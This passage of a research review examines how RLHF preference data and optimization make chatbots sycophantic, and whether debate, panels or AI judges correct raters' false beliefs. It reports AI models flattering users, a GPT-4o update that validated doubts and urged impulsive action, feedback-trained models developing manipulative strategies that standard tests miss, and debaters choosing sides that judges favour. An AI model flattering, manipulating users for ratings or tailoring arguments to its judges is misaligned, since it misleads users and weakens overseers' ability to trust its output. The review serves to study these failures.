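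In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests when each request had only a few raters, as is typical in RLHF. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Part of this difference could come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. PluriHarms leaves open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

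Direct comparisons between two responses can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, people would match their earlier choices at this rate if they picked their usual favorite 80% of the time. Choices originally marked "slightly better" were less consistent than those marked "much better", and the researchers used only the "much better" choices to test their models.

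Such instability limits how many choices can come from firm beliefs, but shared beliefs can still bias the data. Random changes of mind tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, whereas a misconception that many raters share pushes their choices in the same direction. Filtering out inconsistent raters won't remove this bias, because someone who is certain that summer comes from Earth being closer to the Sun will prefer that explanation every time.

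### Could stress change what raters prefer?

A rater's choices may also depend on her state of mind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who are stressed for long periods or see a lot of distressing material may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation. This would differ from self-agreement, because a stressed rater might reward a comforting response whether or not it supports her beliefs.

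They describe the effect on the data with a simple formula:

observed preference = p₀ + f × δ.

Here p₀ is the probability that unstressed raters prefer a particular response, f is the share of ratings made under stress, and δ is how much stress changes that probability. If raters make 20% of ratings under stress, and stress raises their chance of choosing a comforting response by 15 percentage points, the overall probability rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters to work under the same conditions would not reduce this shift.

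These numbers are only illustrations, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any raters. The evidence they cite about psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, where workers repeatedly see violent or abusive material. They propose testing whether preferences change during a work session or after raters have seen more sensitive prompts. They note that preference datasets usually don't record raters' breaks, workload or previous exposure to such material, so outside researchers would have to rely on indirect signs such as timestamps and topics.

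The formula also applies to a shared misconception. If 40% of raters believe that summer happens because Earth is closer to the Sun, and this makes them 50 points more likely to choose an answer that supports it, overall preference for that answer rises by 20 points. A company might detect the effect of stress by showing a rater the same pair of answers at the start and end of a shift, but this test would miss a misconception because it would affect both choices.

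### What the datasets leave out

No public preference dataset seems to record what raters believed about each question before they read the responses, although one may exist. Bai and colleagues surveyed their workers about characteristics such as age and education, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody can link the answers to individual ratings. The COVID-19 consultancy study did record people's initial answers, but it asked them to judge claims, not to choose between responses.

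Research on other kinds of labels gives some reason to expect an effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Sap and colleagues, who found that people's beliefs and identities influence which language they label as toxic. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether PluriHarms raters' ideology and psychological traits predicted inconsistency, and found that they explained little of it. They did not test whether raters favored responses that matched their own beliefs. General traits would be a poor substitute for data on specific beliefs, since politics is a weak predictor of whether someone knows why summer is warm.

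Sharma and colleagues could have tested for self-agreement in the misconception experiment by first asking each rater whether the statement was true. Five people judged every pair, so the researchers could then have compared believers and doubters who read the same two responses. If believers chose the false response more often, its persuasiveness alone could not explain the difference. But believers might also know less about the subject and be easier to persuade for that reason, so the researchers would have needed to test raters' knowledge separately.

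## How can training turn a small tilt in the labels into a habit of agreeing?

Raters in the public preference datasets favor agreement only modestly, but training on their choices can still make a chatbot agree far more often. The chatbot learns to produce the responses that score highest, not to match the raters' split, and a slim majority of raters can decide which responses score highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the conditions under which this happens.

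### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Take the user who asks why July is so hot, "given that we're nearest the Sun then". Call this prompt x. Some responses, y₁, agree with the false belief, and others, y₀, correct it. Developers commonly fit a reward model's scores, r(x, y), with the Bradley-Terry model of choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)).

P is the share of comparisons in which raters pick y₁, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Running the formula backward shows what difference in scores a given split implies:

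r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Many responses could agree with the user or correct her, so Shapira and colleagues average over them. Their bias statistic, B(x), is the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over every pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, weighted by how likely the model was to write each response before this stage of training. The reward gap, Δ(x), is the average score of the agreeing responses minus the average score of the correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that B(x) equals Δ(x) if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the company has unlimited data.

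Suppose 60% of raters share the misconception about July and pick the agreeing response 80% of the time. The others pick it 30% of the time, perhaps because it is more polite or better written. Overall, raters pick it in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% of comparisons. If the agreeing responses don't differ from one another in quality, and neither do the correcting ones, the reward gap between the two kinds is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

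Real choices never fit the model perfectly, but a large enough bias in the labels still produces a positive gap when the fit is poor. If all the probabilities in this example lie between 20% and 80%, the proof guarantees this as long as the reward model's predictions for these pairs are off by less than about 6 percentage points on average.

### From a reward gap to more agreement

The company then trains the chatbot to score highly without changing too much. In the standard formulation, it maximizes

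average reward − (1/β) × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's response probabilities have moved from those of the base model, meaning the model before this stage. The optimization strength, β, determines how much movement the company tolerates in exchange for reward. The best solution takes the base model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(βr), and rescales:

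π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z.

Here π_base and π_β are the probabilities of response y before and after training, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the base model agrees with the July premise 30% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 3 to 7. A reward gap of 0.405 multiplies these odds by 1.5 for each unit of β. At β = 1 the odds become 4.5 to 7, so the chatbot agrees 39% of the time. This rises to 76% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10, although raters preferred agreement in only 60% of comparisons.

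The result depends on how many raters share the misconception:

| Raters who share it | Comparisons won by agreement | Reward gap | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | −0.405 | 22% | 5% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.405 | 39% | 76% |
| 100% | 80% | 1.386 | 63% | over 99% |

Training makes the chatbot agree with the user more often when more than 40% of raters hold the misconception, and correct the user more often when fewer do. The threshold is below half because raters who hold the misconception choose more decisively than those who don't.

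Shapira and colleagues' general result covers cases where the responses of each kind differ in quality. Let A(x, y) be 1 if a response agrees with the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

The covariance, taken over the base model's responses, is positive if e^(βr) is higher on average for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. In the 60% example at β = 1, it is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.105. Dividing by Z = 1.15 gives the increase of 9 percentage points, from 30% to 39%.

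The factor 0.3 × 0.7 shrinks toward zero if the base model almost always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues' inference that a model confident in its own knowledge is practically immune holds only for weak optimization. With the same reward gap but stronger optimization, a base model that agrees only 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time at β = 5 and 37% at β = 10.

The average gap can also be misleading. Suppose raters pick nine out of every ten agreeing responses 60% of the time, but pick the tenth only 1% of the time because it is badly written. Raters still prefer the agreeing response in 54% of comparisons, yet the average gap is slightly negative (−0.09) because the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins. Very weak optimization would then reduce agreement slightly. At β = 1, however, agreement would rise to 37%, because training can drop the badly written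 responses and keep the rest. The sign of the average gap therefore reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimization is weak.

### Do real reward models favor agreement?

To see how often a positive gap occurs, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an objection. In one prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They scored the responses with three public reward models, each trained on human comparisons.

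The three reward models gave the correction a higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30–40%. This share was similar for all three models, though the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?"

The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimization. In the July example, if every agreeing response outscores every correcting one, the best of four responses will agree unless all four are corrections, so the chatbot agrees 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. This result depends only on how the responses rank, not on the size of the gap.

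As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. The same model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before.

Some match was almost guaranteed here, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses. The test shows that a gap measured on responses one model was instructed to write carries over to another model's ordinary responses. But it can't show that raters' bias caused the gap, because the researchers never measured raters' choices on these prompts.

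Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may partly reflect style. They didn't control for length or tone, and a model told to support the user may sound more encouraging or assertive than one told to be accurate. Some prompts also contain no false belief worth correcting. In one, the user asks for the chatbot's favorite color and suggests blue.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested newer reward models. To rule out ordinary errors, it kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time. The model that led a standard leaderboard did so 31% of the time.

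### Are raters agreeing with the user or with themselves?

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favor agreement because they want to support the user or spare her embarrassment, or because of self-agreement. They conjecture that if self-agreement matters a lot, author-coupled labelling should produce more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than labelling by independent raters. They did not test either idea.

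In the July example, suppose everyone who sincerely writes the prompt believes its premise. Author-coupled labelling then corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where agreement reaches 63% at β = 1. With independent raters, agreement would fall to 22% if only 20% of them shared the misconception, but it would still rise, although less steeply, if 60% did. The conjecture therefore predicts that separating prompt writing from labelling will work best against rare misconceptions and do little about common ones.

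An experiment could test this by asking people what they believe about a range of claims, then having them write questions that take those beliefs for granted. The researchers would show each question, with one response that agrees with the belief and one that doesn't, to three people: the question's author, someone else who shares the belief, and someone who doesn't. If the other believers favor the agreeing response more than the nonbelievers do, that points to self-agreement. If the authors favor it more than the other believers do, writing the question has an effect of its own, perhaps because people dislike being corrected. The researchers could then train a reward model on each group's choices, compare how strongly the models favor agreement, and train chatbots with them to see whether the difference persists.

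The experiment should also include users who are right. Suppose a user correctly says that July is hot because of the Earth's tilt, but the rater thinks distance is the cause. A rater who wants to please the user would choose the response that agrees with the user, while one who favors responses that match their own beliefs would choose the response that wrongly corrects the user.

For the same reason, self-agreement could make a chatbot inaccurate as well as sycophantic. A rater who believes in the distance explanation will also reward it when the user simply asks why summer is warm. A chatbot trained on enough of these choices might give the false explanation to everyone, including users who have expressed no opinion.

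### Can a penalty cancel the tilt?

Changing who rates the responses may be expensive, so Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead. On prompts that contain a false belief, the company would subtract a penalty λ from the score of every response that agrees with it:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λA(x, y).

They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above the base model's level:

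λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}.

m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average over the correcting ones. In the July example, when 60% of raters share the misconception, the penalty λ is 0.405, exactly enough to cancel the reward gap, so agreement stays at 30%. If only 20% share it, the penalty is zero and training can reduce agreement as before.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase in false agreement, this penalty changes the trained chatbot least. Every agreeing response loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, and the chatbot still prefers a clear one to a muddled one. But the penalty doesn't reduce the base model's 30% rate of false agreement, so a company that wants a lower rate needs a larger penalty.

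The company also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can fail to correct a false premise without explicitly endorsing it. If the detector misses such responses, training will favor them, because they are rewarded for pleasing raters and not penalized for agreeing.

A detector isn't enough either, because the penalty applies only to prompts with a false belief, and someone has to identify those prompts. If the company penalized agreement everywhere, the chatbot would learn to contradict users who are right. If the people who identify false beliefs share the raters' misconception, they won't flag the July prompt.

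Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this kind. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to score each response for sycophancy. They then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. To test the penalty, they asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems and told it that the user either liked or disliked each one. Best-of-N sampling with the ordinary reward made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion as N grew, but with the penalty the feedback depended on it less. This test doesn't require deciding whether the user is right, because a poem's quality doesn't change with the user's opinion of it.

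The habit of agreeing is harder to remove on factual questions. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user. The technique worked for simpler biases, such as a preference for long or short answers, but it could not reduce support for users' wrong suggestions without also reducing support for right ones or causing other problems.

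*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect sycophancy without knowing whether the user is right. A grader compares a response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance differs, the opinion probably influenced the response. The researchers built a reward from 89 separately scored behaviors, increased the penalty for sycophancy, and trained three models on poems and mathematical solutions. The models' ratings of the same text then depended less on whether the user liked or disliked it, and this improvement extended to arguments.

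The user's opinion still had some influence even under large penalties. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to grading errors, since a large penalty can make the reward favor a sycophantic response that the grader mistakenly passed. They also trained the models to imitate responses selected from a fixed pool, so they don't know how well the penalty would work if a model could search for the grader's weaknesses during reinforcement learning.

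This method would also miss the worst effect of self-agreement. A chatbot that has learned the distance explanation outright would give it with or without the user's remark about July, so the grader would find no change and apply no penalty.

### Mixed results with the reward model behind Claude 2

Sharma and colleagues studied how sycophancy changed when Anthropic optimized responses against the reward model it used for Claude 2. That reward model was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. The researchers measured three kinds of sycophancy: adjusting feedback on an argument to fit the user's opinion of it, changing a factual answer to match the user's guess, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

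When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, the chatbot became less likely to change its answers or repeat the mistake about the poet. But when the same reward model was used in the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and repetition of the mistake both increased.

The covariance result allows for this, because the effect of a reward depends on which responses the base model tends to write. But the result is for an idealized case in which training finds the best response probabilities for each prompt separately. Actual reinforcement learning adjusts one set of parameters on many prompts at once, so what a chatbot learns from coding questions can affect how it talks about poems.

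Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model with a short exchange added to its input, in which the user asked for truthful answers. This version consistently picked less sycophantic responses than the ordinary one. In another test, a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred a truthful response would have picked a sycophantic one only about 25% of the time, so the reward model often picked a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available.

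These results are stronger evidence that the reward model failed to remove sycophancy than that it created it. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of training that made a model too agreeable is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

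The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

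Adding a second reward signal can tip the balance toward agreement. Suppose the main signal scores an agreeing response 0.2 points below a correction, while the thumbs signal scores it 1 point above. The combined reward will favor agreement once the thumbs signal has more than a sixth of the total weight. Stronger optimization then makes the chatbot agree more, whereas below that weight it makes the chatbot correct users more.

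OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update. User trials were a poor safeguard here because they measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded.

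Thumbs feedback is usually author-coupled, so the episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture but doesn't test it. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also reported nothing about users' beliefs, and a user may press thumbs-up because she feels understood, whether or not she thinks the response is true.

Experiments suggest that sycophancy may not be the only risk. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that models trained on feedback from simulated users could develop manipulative strategies for getting positive ratings. Many of these models scored little higher on standard sycophancy tests than before this training, so a company that runs such a test before release could still miss the problem.

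### A tilt without human raters

Companies can replace human raters with an AI judge that follows a written rubric. This removes the raters' beliefs from the process, but the rubric may still favor agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy in the instructions. Some of the rubrics still rewarded agreement. The one for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

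The researchers trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps with a rubric that emphasized either one of the values or its opposite. They then counted how often each copy agreed with a claim it should have challenged.

| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement from emphasizing the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

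At the end of training, the rate averaged 39.88% with the values emphasized and 36.93% with their opposites emphasized. Training with a neutral judge produced 37.89%, so emphasizing the values added about two points. All 20 values showed a difference in the same direction, with the largest for supportiveness (5.98 points).

Shapira and colleagues' theory suggests this kind of steady growth as optimization gets stronger. But the effect is small, given that some rubrics came close to an explicit instruction to reward agreement. The researchers had also searched for values likely to have this effect. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

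### Which stage of training is responsible?

Two recent papers, which both studied the open model OLMo 3 7B, reach different conclusions about how much preference data contributes to sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared preference data with the data used in supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses. In three families of open models, the average example was about equally sycophantic at both stages. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples during fine-tuning, which also used the four most sycophantic datasets in each family.

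*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how OLMo 3 7B behaved after each stage of training. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The rate stayed high after the reinforcement learning that followed.

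The second measurement is better evidence about what causes the model's behavior, because the number of sycophantic examples in the training data doesn't determine how much the model learns from them. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate a response, while DPO teaches it whatever distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one, so a small but consistent difference can have a large effect.

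That difference need not come from a rater's beliefs. In the DPO experiments, the trained model's sycophancy depended on the difference in sycophancy between the model that wrote the chosen responses and the model that wrote the rejected ones. This happened even with neutral data, so a chatbot can apparently learn a habit of agreeing from pairs in which nobody rewarded agreement with a mistake.

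## Do opposing arguments, panels or model judges correct for prior belief?

A company that corrects its preference data after collecting it has to know which of its raters' beliefs are false. It would be simpler if raters judged AI output well whatever they believed. In two experiments, people judged claims more accurately after two AIs had argued opposite sides, although more than half of the answers that were wrong at first stayed wrong. Panels help when most of their members don't share the mistake. AI judges can also have false beliefs.

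### Telling people to consider the opposite

Two of the researchers behind the 1979 capital punishment experiment later looked for a way to reduce the bias they had found. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that people misjudge evidence because they fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs.

Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants. One tested how people judge new evidence on social issues, and the other tested how they check their impression of someone's personality. The researchers prompted people to consider the opposite by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Both experiments also included instructions to be as fair and unbiased as possible, but considering the opposite reduced bias more.

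A likely reason is that people who dismiss an unwelcome study already think they are being fair, so an instruction to be fair gives them nothing new to do. Considering the opposite gives them a specific task. A rater who believes that summer happens because the Earth is closer to the Sun would have to ask what the world would look like if distance didn't matter, and might then remember that Australia has winter in July.

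But she can only use what she already knows. An AI that argues the other side can supply facts she would not have thought of. It can also talk her out of a correct belief, as consultants in the COVID-19 study often did.

### Does an AI opponent do the same work?

Rahman and colleagues also had their judges assess COVID-19 claims after a debate. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. The table compares judges' accuracy before and after each of 448 debates with their accuracy in 448 consultancy sessions.

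| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Skeptics and mainstream judges both gained about seven points in accuracy from debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy had made them less accurate, while skeptics had improved somewhat under it. The advantage was not statistically significant for skeptics (p = .2), and a direct test of the difference between the groups was inconclusive (p = .13).

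According to counts derived from the published percentages, judges gave up a wrong first answer in 74 of 165 debates (45%) and 79 of 173 consultancy sessions (46%). They gave up a right first answer in 43 of 283 debates (15%) and 85 of 275 consultancy sessions (31%). Debate therefore corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did, and its advantage came from fewer judges abandoning a right answer.

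For false confirmation, a narrower comparison is more useful. In a debate, one AI always backs the judge's first answer and another opposes it. Consultancy sessions in which the AI agreed with the judge show what happens without the opponent:

| Judge's first answer | Gave it up after hearing only an AI that agreed | Gave it up after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19% | 45% |
| Right | 10% | 15% |

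The opponent more than doubled the rate at which judges abandoned a mistake that an AI had supported, and judges gave up few right answers. Among the remedies discussed here, this one has the most direct evidence on wrong AI arguments that match an evaluator's belief. The finding is consistent with a smaller result from Recchia and colleagues, whose participants moved less toward a model's wrong answers after reading arguments for both sides.

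Judges also seem to have learned something from the debates. The imaginary judges described earlier, who either know the answer or guess and never evaluate an argument, would change right and wrong guesses equally often, so their accuracy would stay at 63.2%. The actual rise to 70.1% suggests that people could tell better arguments from worse ones, although some may have improved by thinking about the claim again.

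Debaters rarely won by exposing bad logic. Two AI models classified the tactics, and both found conflicting evidence in 67% of the claims debated but an appeal to inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7–8%, compared with at most 3% under consultancy. Opponents mainly contributed competing evidence, which can help a judge reach the right verdict even if she never finds the flaw in the argument she first agreed with.

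Whether an opponent is worth having depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were right in 95 of every 100 cases where a user agrees with it, the rates in the table imply that adding an opponent would lead users to drop about five more right answers and about one more wrong one. At these rates, an opponent improves accuracy only if the AI is right in less than about 84% of such cases. This threshold is rough because the five-point increase in abandoned right answers could be due to chance.

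Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 (lower is better). But even after debate, they scored only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 50% confidence.

### People who start with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made sure that about half of their judges started with a false belief. They analyzed answers from 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and planets outside the solar system. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft.

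They then chose between two more specific statements. The first was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, limiting an existing market. The second was that the government had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. People who think supersonic aircraft never worked should find the second more plausible.

In the main debate experiment, 92 people each read one three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and then answered the specific question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant instead, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

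The two groups are hard to compare directly. The consultancy group included more people with true general beliefs (48 of 80, compared with 47 of 92) and started out about ten points more accurate. The difference in final accuracy could also be due to chance. The changes of mind are more informative, and they resemble those in the COVID-19 study:

| | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
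|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Technology claims, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Technology claims, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

People who questioned a consultant about technology abandoned right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, yet their confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 on a 100-point scale. Confidence rose less after debate, from 58.2 to 67.9.

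Debate raised accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with false general beliefs, which is still worse than guessing, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with true ones. Carro and colleagues say that debate benefited the first group considerably more, but that group also had more mistakes to correct. Debate corrected 13 of the first group's 36 wrong answers (36%) and 6 of the second group's 18 (33%). In this small sample, a false general belief made people much more likely to start out wrong, but it didn't make them noticeably harder to correct.

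Stronger beliefs may be harder to change. Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people have weak opinions. People who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than the rest, but the difference was not significant. In the COVID-19 debates, judges corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers they had held with confidence of 40 or less, compared with 33.3% of those held with confidence above 70.

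Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. Eighty-nine people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. After the debate about US policy, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Participants were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% afterward.

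The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate transfers, because final accuracy was practically the same as in the main experiment. But the increase in accuracy was not significant, and the confidence interval for the difference between the experiments runs from −15 to +13 points, so the result is compatible with either full transfer or none. The questions before and after the debate may also have differed in difficulty.

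Debaters can also win for reasons unrelated to the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 369 people, found that manipulative styles of argument moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

A debater that is told what a judge believes might also exploit that. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave AI models a description of the judge and let them choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge would favor, even though the researchers had designed the judge to disagree with the model's own earlier answers. That experiment used moral and political questions with no agreed answer, and an AI made the final decisions. In the two experiments with human judges, the debaters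 were assigned sides and were not told what the judges believed.

### When does a panel help?

A company can also ask several raters to judge the same response and accept the majority verdict. If the raters judge independently, the result depends on whether each is more likely than not to be right:

| Chance that one rater favors a falsehood | Majority of 5 favors it | Majority of 25 favors it |
|---|---|---|
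| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Adding raters improves the better panel and worsens the other. To move from the top row to the bottom one, the company has to change who the raters are.

Suppose people who hold a misconception favor a false answer 75% of the time, and everyone else favors it 25% of the time. A panel of five believers, deciding by majority vote, will choose the false answer 90% of the time. If only three of the five are believers, that falls to 62%, and with two it falls to 38%. Diversity of belief matters more than the number of raters. But a cross-section of the public won't help if most of the public shares the misconception. The company then needs raters who know the subject, or a way to give their votes more weight.

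Carro and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the voter's confidence. Using data they already had, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. The weighted vote was right in 45.8% of groups before the debate and 65.3% afterward (p = .028). Without weighting, the figures were 43.1% and 62.5%.

These increases show the effect of debate on groups, not the effect of voting. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, 58.6% of individual judges were right after the debate. A majority of three independent voters with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time, almost exactly what the researchers found. Voting therefore added about four percentage points, and weighting by confidence added about three more, which amounts to two groups out of 72.

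Confidence also helped identify correct judgments. Across the debate and deliberation experiments, 61.3% of all judgments after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. A company could keep the confident verdicts and send the rest to specialists. This would be less safe after consultancy, which raised confidence without improving accuracy.

The groups' beliefs mattered more than the voting method. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 86% of groups where most members held the true general belief, but in 44% of groups where most held the false one. The second figure was up from 19%, but panels like these would still have produced more wrong labels than right ones.

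In two experiments, discussion raised people's confidence without clearly improving their accuracy. In one, 127 people read a debate and then discussed the question in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. In the other, 105 people each discussed the question with two AI models that argued opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. Carro and colleagues cite Baccini and colleagues, who found that whether confirmation bias helps or harms a group depends on how strong the bias is, and that small groups are more likely than large ones to find the truth.

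### Do model judges escape the problem?

An AI judge doesn't get tired and costs far less than a panel of specialists. But it learns from text that people wrote, so it may pick up their misconceptions. Researchers have studied how false beliefs affect AI judges mostly by telling a model what to believe.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge and had it judge debates in that role. These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew about the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

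The personas apparently improved the model's judgment without making it hold people's beliefs and then overcome them, and they reveal little about how people with those beliefs would judge. If the personas had reproduced people's mistakes, their accuracy should have stayed close to people's. In debates, the persona judges agreed with their human counterparts only 66.1% of the time, slightly less than GPT-4o did without a persona (67.9%). By comparison, two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated.

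Carro and colleagues tested several models weaker than the debaters as judges. The models judged debates either without an assigned belief or after the researchers told them to hold a true or false general belief. The table shows their accuracy before and after the debate, with figures for people with false beliefs for comparison.

| Judge | No assigned belief | False general belief |
|---|---|---|
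| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| People | – | 20.0% → 44.4% |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The smallest models could do much worse after debates. Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

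When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 became less accurate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its mistakes. None improved as much as people did. But the researchers had instructed the models to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the false answer may be following the first half of that instruction, so the right-hand column is weak evidence of how it handles misconceptions from its training.

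Mistakes that a model makes without any assigned belief are better evidence on that question. In that condition, Claude Sonnet 4 initially gave 28 wrong answers and 162 right ones. After debate, it corrected 5 of the wrong answers (18%) and abandoned 17 of the right ones. People corrected 35% of their wrong answers in the same kind of debate. This is a small sample from one model, and stronger models have appeared since, but it gives no reason to assume that an AI judge will give up its own misconceptions more readily than a person.

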